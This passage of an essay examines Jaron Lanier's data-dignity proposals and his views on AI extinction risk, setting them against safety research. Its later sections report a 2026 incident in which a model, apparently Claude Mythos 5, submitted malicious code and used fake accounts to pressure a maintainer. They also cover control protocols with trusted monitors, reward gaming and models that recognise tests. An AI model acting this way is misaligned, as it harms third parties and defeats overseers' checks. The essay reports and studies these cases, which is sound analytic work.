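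An exact calculation needs the value of every possible group of contributors. Three contributors form eight groups, counting the empty one, and 30 form more than a billion. For a language model, finding the value of one group would mean training a new model on that group's data alone, so any working scheme would have to approximate.

The formula also rewards cheating. If Ann opens a second account and uploads her fact again, three accounts share the $6, and Ann owns two of them. Her payment rises from $3 to $4 and Bob's falls to $2. A MID would therefore have to check who its members are and whether they made what they submit, a much larger job than passing on payments.

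Researchers have reduced the computation needed for attribution, but the resulting methods do not always measure influence. In 2025 the Allen Institute for AI released OLMoTrace, which searches trillions of words of training text in seconds for exact matches with a model's answer. A match shows that the words were in the training data, but not that the model would have answered differently without them. Tyler Chang and colleagues at Google estimated influence more directly, for a model with eight billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and its full training set of 160 billion tokens, or word fragments. Their method was better than an old keyword-search method at finding passages that made the model more likely to produce a given fact, but worse at finding passages that stated the fact. A payment scheme would have to choose which kind of passage to reward, and the choice would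 change who received the money.

### What Microsoft has tested

In a recent experiment reported in *DataDignity*, Li, Banburski-Fahey and Lanier (2026) trained nine language models on 3,537 encyclopedia-style articles about people, places and things that do not exist, so that they would know which article held each answer. They then asked the models questions about the articles and tried to identify the article behind each response. To make this harder, they added decoys that kept an article's topic and much of its wording but removed or changed the facts needed for the answer.

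Their best method was a separate program, trained on examples, that scores how well an article and a response fit together. On average, it placed a correct source among its top ten candidates 52.2% of the time, compared with 37.3% for the best of eleven standard search methods. Its success rate was 77.2% for plain questions but only 17.7% for questions that approached the fact indirectly. The gains over standard search were largest for the bigger models, which is encouraging for Lanier, though the biggest had only about eight billion parameters.

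This is good evidence that some traces of a source survive training, but it falls well short of a payment system. The experiment produced a list of ten candidates, but did not calculate the share each contributor would be owed. The invented facts also came from one article and its variants, whereas a real fact may appear on thousands of pages. Li and colleagues warn that a high rank does not prove that a document caused an answer, and they offer the method as an aid for human auditors. They also did not trace anything to a person, because three language models had written the articles.

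Microsoft Research's *Project Provenance* (2026) studies how people understand labels and watermarks that indicate where a picture or video came from and whether someone has altered it. Despite its similar name, it does not trace a model's answers to training data or pay anyone. A project described in ITdaily's *Microsoft Aims to Acknowledge Relevant AI Training Data in Responses* is closer to Lanier's aim. Microsoft sought researchers for it to train models in a way that keeps the influence of the training data visible.

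### Setting a price

Before attribution can divide money, someone must decide how much there is to divide. Arrieta Ibarra and colleagues acknowledged that computing power, programmers and entrepreneurs also contribute to what AI earns, and that nobody had measured data's proper share. They proposed paying for data's marginal value, meaning the improvement that an additional piece brings. In *Should we treat data as labor?*, a Brookings Institution commentary, Lanier, Weyl and their co-authors also raised the possibility of a minimum data wage.

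Most people could receive very little. OpenAI's annualised revenue passed $20 billion at the end of 2025. Dividing all of it equally among the world's roughly six billion internet users would give each person about $3.30 a year and leave nothing for computers or staff. Ten times the revenue would give each person about $33.

Lanier answers that the shares would not be equal and the total would not stay the same. He expects payment to draw out better data and create new kinds of creative work, with small royalties building up over a lifetime. Part of this has already happened. Mercor, a company that recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to produce training material, said in 2025 that it was paying them more than $1.5 million a day, at an average of over $85 an hour. AI companies do pay for human knowledge when they cannot get it free, but they pay an ordinary wage, once, for work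 they have ordered. Mercor's example therefore gives little reason to expect payment for old forum posts that are already in the training data.

### Who would sell, and who would pay

Paying for data could also mean that only well-off people keep their privacy. Someone behind on the rent has more reason to sell medical records than someone with savings. Lanier replies that a price protects privacy, because companies that now collect everything for free would have to decide what was worth buying. A MID could also refuse a bad offer for all its members.

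That protection weakens if the buyer can get the same information elsewhere. One person's genetic data reveals much about her siblings, and one side of a conversation reveals much of the other. *Data coalitions and escrow agents*, from RadicalxChange, an organisation that Weyl founded, notes that private ownership therefore leads to a race to the bottom, because if somebody is going to sell, each person does better to sell first and for less. Noema's *A View Of The Future Of Our Data* imagines a law under which coalitions bargain for millions of members, who vote on decisions and can leave for another coalition. Collective bargaining would help, but competing coalitions could still undercut one another unless the law set a minimum price.

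In *We Should Be Paid To Not Interact With the Internet*, a letter responding to Lanier's proposal, Hibbard (2019) worried that paying people to interact would help the buyers build AI systems to control society. Such a system would need a predictive model of society, and so as much contact with people as possible. Payment would bring in that contact, especially from people who had lost their jobs to AI. Lanier can't easily dismiss this concern, since he objects to social media because companies measure people closely and then steer them. A MID could refuse to sell data for such purposes, but only if it knew what the buyer intended.

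Another difficulty is that models now learn partly by trial and error, from automatically checked answers that no person wrote. Lanier can reply that the model could not have begun without human writing, and that the Shapley method gives anything indispensable a share of all that follows. This is a fair reply for today's language models, but it spreads the credit over nearly everyone whose writing the model first learned from. The companies that supplied the computing power and the checker can also claim to be indispensable. As models gain more of their skill through trial and error, paying individuals for particular answers will make less sense, and the case for paying everybody will get stronger.

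### What AI companies have paid

So far, AI companies have paid for existing work according to ownership and bargaining power. In 2024 Reuters reported that Google would pay Reddit about $60 million a year for access to its posts. The people who wrote the posts got no share. That year OpenAI also signed a five-year agreement with News Corp, which News Corp's *Wall Street Journal* valued at more than $250 million.

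A book deal came closer to data dignity. In November 2024 the publisher HarperCollins offered some of its authors a three-year licence for AI training at $5,000 per title, with half going to the author. Authors could refuse. Bloomberg identified the buyer as Microsoft, Lanier's employer. Microsoft was thus willing to seek individual writers' consent and pay them, but the flat rate did not depend on how much a model used each book.

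Anthropic's settlement with authors is larger. In September 2025 the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The judge had already ruled that training on the books was fair use, which requires no permission under American copyright law. Anthropic was therefore paying for how it got the books, and a company that bought and scanned every copy might owe their authors nothing more. Copyright also protects a text's wording, not the facts in it, so Ann, Bob and Cy would have no claim under present law. Data dignity would need either a new legal right or companies that pay voluntarily.

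None of these agreements required anyone to trace an answer to its source. Payment by use is more practical when a system looks up a page before answering, because the company can record which page the system used. In 2025 the AI search company Perplexity set aside $42.5 million to share with publishers on roughly this basis. This arrangement pays publishers for the pages the system looks up but doesn't pay the people whose writing was used to train the model.

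### Basic income and data dividends

Many people in the AI industry expect governments to support displaced workers through a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone regardless of work. In a 2026 Foresight Institute podcast, *The AI future where humans get paid to be creative*, Lanier called basic income unstable and argued for an economy in which people earn money from their contributions to AI. He and Weyl had objected in a 2018 paper that relying on basic income means accepting the displacement of workers and asking them to find dignity in leisure. According to an article in MIT Technology Review, basic income might keep people out of poverty, but it would treat them as unable to provide for themselves and would not recognise what they had earned.

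This argument has some force for translators, who do useful work that someone else sells, but less for people whose data nobody wants. Illness, age or an ordinary life could leave someone with very little to sell, and royalties can stop just as a government can cut a benefit. The fear that a guaranteed income would lead people to give up work also has only modest support. In an American trial with results published in 2024, OpenResearch gave 1,000 people on low incomes $1,000 a month for three years, and they worked about 1.3 hours a week less than a comparison group. Jobs were still available, however, so the trial could not show how people would live if AI had taken most of them. A society could also have both schemes, with data payments on top of a basic income.

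Two American politicians tried to turn payment for data into policy. In February 2019 Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, told the state legislature that he had asked his staff to develop a "data dividend" so that residents could share in the wealth their data creates. He did not say how much it would pay or how it would work, and California has not enacted a data dividend. In June 2020 Andrew Yang, who had campaigned for president on basic income, started the Data Dividend Project. He hoped to sign up a million people and use California's new privacy law to bargain for them, much as a mediator of individual data (MID) would, but the project never secured regular payments from the large platforms. Yang also chaired the advisory board for Proposition 24, which California's voters passed that November. It strengthened their privacy rights and created an agency to enforce them, but it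 did not require companies to pay anyone for data.

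## Lanier's answer to fears of extinction

Lanier thinks AI could lead to human extinction. In a 2023 interview with UnHerd, he said that he was "not anti-doomist" and that "we could confuse ourselves into extinction with our own code". His website lists a *Guardian* interview from November 2022, days before ChatGPT came out, with the headline "Extinction is on the table". But he rejects the story in which a new creature wakes up inside a computer and decides to get rid of people.

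Lanier told UnHerd that the story people tell about AI matters because those who see AI as an alien intelligence feel awe and can't think of much to do about it. He predicted that if they treat AI as a human project instead, outcomes like those in *The Matrix* or *Terminator* "become vanishingly unlikely".

Lanier did not sign the March 2023 open letter that asked laboratories to stop training their most powerful models for six months because, he said, it still treated the technology as an alien entity, and nobody can know what regulation would help with an alien entity. But a government can limit the computing power a company uses without deciding what a model is.

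His main comparison is with the Boeing 737 Max, whose flight control software contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Lanier blames the "surrounding stuff": Boeing withheld information about the software, trained pilots badly and charged extra for some features. But the software was also faulty. It relied on a single sensor and could push the plane's nose down repeatedly when that sensor failed, so Boeing had to rewrite it to compare two. Nobody at Boeing had mistaken the software for a creature, so the crashes are little evidence of the harm that mistake does, but they show that a simple program acting on bad information can cause a disaster that trained people fail to prevent.

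### AI as a religion

Lanier thinks the story of the creature is religious. In "The First Church of Robotics", an opinion essay for the *New York Times* (2010), he said Singularity University, a Silicon Valley institution, was preaching that one day soon the internet would suddenly come together into an AI far smarter than all people combined. In a passage quoted in The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier on the Religion of Singularity* (2010), he wrote that engineers liked the story because they fear death as much as anyone else and want an answer to it.

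In "The Myth of AI", Lanier added an economic argument. He said priests have often told people to work for a god when the work benefited the priests, as with the pyramids, which were supposedly built for a deity but served an elite. In the same way, he argued, translators and others supply the data, but the AI gets the credit and whoever owns the biggest computers gets most of the money. The owners may sincerely believe what they say about AI, and Lanier says he likes most of them.

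Lanier holds that people who long for superintelligence and people who dread it share a faith that, past some threshold, one being will hold supreme power. In his 2026 lecture at Brown University, he called this being a "super alien angel" that people expect to save them or kill them.

The argument helps show who gains from talking about AI this way, but it cannot show that the danger is imaginary. The Frailest Thing's *Jaron Lanier Wants to Secularize AI* points out that the religion is much older than Lanier supposed, citing the historian David Noble, who traced it to the Middle Ages. Since then, people have attached hopes of salvation to machines whether or not they worked. The warnings also don't come only from people who profit. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely about the risks. Lanier's examples of overpromising in 2014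 were fully self-driving cars and programs that could hold a full conversation, both of which companies now sell.

Glen Weyl, Lanier's co-author on data dignity, thinks superintelligence has existed for thousands of years as a collective system that regulates itself, and that AI becomes dangerous when it is separated from people, according to Harvard's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence* (2025). Governments and companies are collectives that can do what no individual could. They can also do enormous harm, and they are restrained partly by members who sometimes refuse to go along, which the people who wrote a model's training data have no chance to do.

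### Killer drones and bad goals

In 2014 Lanier tested the idea of an AI takeover with a thought experiment in which somebody designs a small assassination drone that anyone can make cheaply on a 3D printer. Teenagers or terrorists might print great numbers of them and kill people at random, or an AI system might take over the printers and do the same. Lanier asked whether it makes any difference which one happens.

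Lanier concluded that the danger lies in the actuator, the part that acts on the physical world, and not in whatever directs it. Enough drones would be dangerous even if a random process directed them. He thought that worrying about autonomous programs let technologists avoid the uncomfortable political problem of stopping people from doing harm with dangerous devices.

This is sensible advice about drones, since a rule that keeps them from spreading works against both threats. But the two scenarios would have to be stopped in different ways. Police can arrest teenagers, who also get scared and fall out with each other. A sufficiently capable program could run on thousands of machines and look for another method if somebody switched off the printers. Lanier said in 2014 that no existing algorithm was good enough to run the drones, and he was right at the time. Language models now operate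 computers. Their actuator is the ability to run commands and send messages. Customers are paying for that ability, so nobody can lock it away like a weapon.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, answered in the same Edge exchange. His worry, as quoted in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk*, is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality decisions". By quality he meant how well a decision serves the goal people have given the system. He argued that people can't fully specify what they value, and that a capable enough system will try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help with almost any task.

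Russell also put the first problem mathematically. When a system optimises a function of n variables and its goal depends on only k of them, it will often set the others to extreme values. Suppose a program divides 100 hours of staff time between production (p) and safety checks (c), so that p + c = 100, and its goal is to make p as large as possible. The best answer is p = 100 and c = 0. The program cuts safety checks because each hour of checking uses up an hour of production and adds nothing to the score, not because it is hostile to safety.

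Lanier and Russell both use the story of the genie. In the USC Annenberg essay, Lanier warns that a creature might twist whatever people ask of it, and he advises them to stop thinking of AI as a creature. Russell's genie grants the wish exactly as worded, so a badly worded wish would still be a problem even if people thought of AI as a collaboration.

Lanier's own account of social media illustrates Russell's point. The program that adjusts a feed has no inner life, but it drifts towards posts that make users angry because its goal leaves out whether they are better off. Lanier could therefore accept Russell's argument without believing that AI is a being. They would then disagree only about how far such a system could get before people stopped it.

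The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, also criticized the Edge discussion, arguing in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org’s conversation on “The Myth of AI”* (2014) that some participants misunderstood the standard case for existential risk. They had probably not had time to read *Superintelligence*, the book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that had helped start the debate.

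### Death by insanity

Lanier's main worry is more gradual than an AI takeover. "To me the danger is that we'll use our technology to become mutually unintelligible", he told the *Guardian* in March 2023, in an interview that REDEF excerpts. He warned that people would no longer act with enough understanding or self-interest to survive. *Will AI make us crazy?* (Stover, 2023) contrasts this with the more common warning that a misaligned system could overpower humanity.

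Lanier also told the newspaper that AI can make fake news faster, cheaper and on a larger scale, and said "that combination is where we might see our extinction" (quoted by Landymore in *VR Pioneer Warns That AI Could Drive Us All Insane*). He called the idea of AI surpassing people silly because AI is made of human abilities. He said that a car goes faster than a runner, but nobody says the car has become a better runner. This is a fair point about words, but it doesn't show that AI is safe.

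He had described part of the mechanism in 2014. A recommendation system learns from people's choices, which earlier recommendations have already shaped. Without a group of people whom the system has never influenced, nobody can tell whether it is measuring tastes or only which manipulations work. Lanier expected "a rise of nonsense" and mass incompetence. The same problem arises when developers train language models on web pages that earlier models wrote.

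Lanier is less clear about how nonsense would lead to extinction. He told UnHerd that social media had made people a little more vain, paranoid and irritable, and that this was enough to change politics. A badly confused society might well mishandle a pandemic or a nuclear crisis, but he doesn't explain how that would happen, and societies have survived a great deal of delusion. His argument starts from better evidence than Russell's but is vaguer about how extinction would follow.

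### Companions and flattery

In "Your A.I. Lover Will Change You", a *New Yorker* essay from March 2025, Lanier extended the worry to AI companions. In a passage quoted in NextDraft's *Can't AI Me Love*, he wrote that if AI lovers become even slightly normal, life will change for people who never use one. He blamed "amnesia and myopia" in the industry more than bad intentions. According to WORLD's *Falling in love with AI?*, he was writing mainly for his fellow Silicon Valley futurists.

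The best evidence for his concern comes from research on flattery. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested 11 leading models and found that they endorsed users' actions 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. They then ran two experiments with 1,604 participants, some of whom discussed a real conflict from their lives with a model. Participants who got flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated these answers as better and were more willing to use the model again.

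This is close to what Lanier means by people becoming unintelligible to each other, and it gives companies a commercial reason to let it happen. But the experiments measured what people intended after a short exchange, not what they did months later. A longer trial had less clear results. Cathy Mengying Fang and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI followed 981 people who used ChatGPT for four weeks in 2025. Heavier users were lonelier, more dependent on the chatbot and less sociable. But participants chose how much to use it, so lonely people may have used it more.

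By autumn 2026 Lanier was accusing AI companies of repeating the mistakes of social media. He described the problem as being "addicted to addiction" and urged the industry to explore non-addictive alternatives, according to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *傑倫·拉尼爾警告：矽谷AI恐陷成癮危機 重蹈社群媒體舊路* (2026). *What if AI systems weren't chatbots?* (2026) suggests some possibilities, including systems that don't converse and chatbots that give users more control. But if people prefer to be flattered, a company that stops flattering them may lose them to a competitor.

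### Removing harmful data

Lanier's main safety proposal is to turn off the influence of bad data sources. He told UnHerd that when a chatbot behaves strangely, the explanation should be that it was imitating something, such as a soap opera or fan fiction.

Experimental evidence now suggests that stories about evil machines help to produce machines that act them out. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Cameron Tice and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on different amounts of text about AI behaving well or badly. More text about AI misbehaving made the models misbehave more in tests, and adding text about AI behaving well cut the rate of misbehavior from 45% to 9%. Lanier has complained about stories of evil machines for decades, although for a different reason.

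In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), Kyle O'Brien and colleagues tested removal more directly by filtering text related to biological weapons out of the training data before building models of the same size. The filtered models lacked the dangerous knowledge and were no worse at unrelated tasks. They also resisted relearning it during as many as 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of the kind of text that had been removed. But they could still use dangerous information supplied in a prompt, so a model with a search engine would be much less safe.

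The experiment also complicates Lanier's advice about bad sources. Much of the risky material in biology comes from competent scientists with good intentions, so developers have to judge what a document contains as well as who wrote it. Even then, they can't always see the problem in the data. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud and colleagues (2025) set up a model to favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the original model named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. A tendency to give harmful answers spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations. The effect disappeared when the two models had different starting points.

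Lanier told UnHerd that models contain no representation of ideas that anyone could reveal, so he considers tracing outputs to people the only route to transparency. His premise was already doubtful in 2023 and is harder to defend now. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a pattern inside one of its models that became active when the Golden Gate Bridge was mentioned, in any of several languages, or shown in a picture. When they strengthened it, the model brought the bridge into nearly every answer. Such patterns may not be ideas in Lanier's sense, but developers can find and adjust them without knowing whose writing they came from.

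### Independent checks

Lanier also favours independent checks on what AI systems do, modelled on multi-factor authentication, in which a user enters a password and then a code from their phone. A thief who has one usually doesn't have the other. If each of two checks on an AI system misses one harmful action in ten, and their mistakes are unrelated, only one in a hundred gets past both. The second check adds nothing if it makes the same mistakes as the first, which could easily happen when both checkers are language models trained on much the same text.

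Researchers who take the possibility of a scheming AI seriously have developed very similar protections. In *AI Control* (2023), Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues assumed that a strong model was trying to slip flawed code past its users. They had a weaker, more trusted model flag suspicious programs, and people reviewed a small number of them. Thinking of the model as an adversary helped these researchers decide what to test, whereas Lanier says it tends to paralyse people.

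### When a model attacks

A recent incident challenges Lanier's position. In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, was testing the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 when the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The institute reported in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) that no harm resulted.

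Lanier could point to the people who gave the model internet access and turned off its cybersecurity safeguards. In *superintelligence is a fairy tale but chasing it can still cause harm*, the computer scientist Cal Newport similarly blames developers for another incident from that summer, in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. He faults them for removing restrictions and running the agents with poor containment, which he compares to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway in the hope that one of them won't crash.

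The model's tactics also had a human precedent. In 2024 a programmer discovered a back door in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. Whoever planted it had gained control after apparently fake accounts pressed the maintainer to accept help. People wrote about the case all over the web, and the model may well have learned from what they wrote.

This explains where the method could have come from, but not why the model used it. When the institute replayed the scenario, telling the model that its target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often. Yet when researchers asked it separately, it often answered that attacking would be harmful. People had written warnings as well as attacks, so being made from people's writing can't explain why the model followed the attacks and not the warnings.

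One explanation comes from Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback. Training rewards models for high scores rather than for actually helping people, and he worries that they are learning to game the grading. This is an example, in a working system, of the badly specified goal Russell describes. If Christiano is right, removing malicious text would not be enough, because the trouble also comes from what developers reward. He told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", *Forbes Australia* reported in *'Sock puppets'* (November 2026). That is one expert's judgement, but it puts the risk far above "vanishingly unlikely".

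Describing the model as though it had a character has also been somewhat useful. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026), Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". Lanier would probably dislike the phrase, but it names a pattern that developers can look for in the next model. Newer Claude models attacked less in the institute's replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested, which makes it harder to know how they would behave outside a test.

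Lanier's best reply is that people choose the rewards as well. He can accept everything Russell and Christiano say about how a system goes wrong and still insist that people set its goal, gave it internet access and decided to release it. Blaming the model leaves out the people who could prevent the next attack. The reply is strong as long as somebody can step in. Christiano fears that at some point nobody will be able to, and knowing who was responsible would not help then. Developers would have to act on Lanier's advice before that point, which means asking what a system might do that none of them intended.
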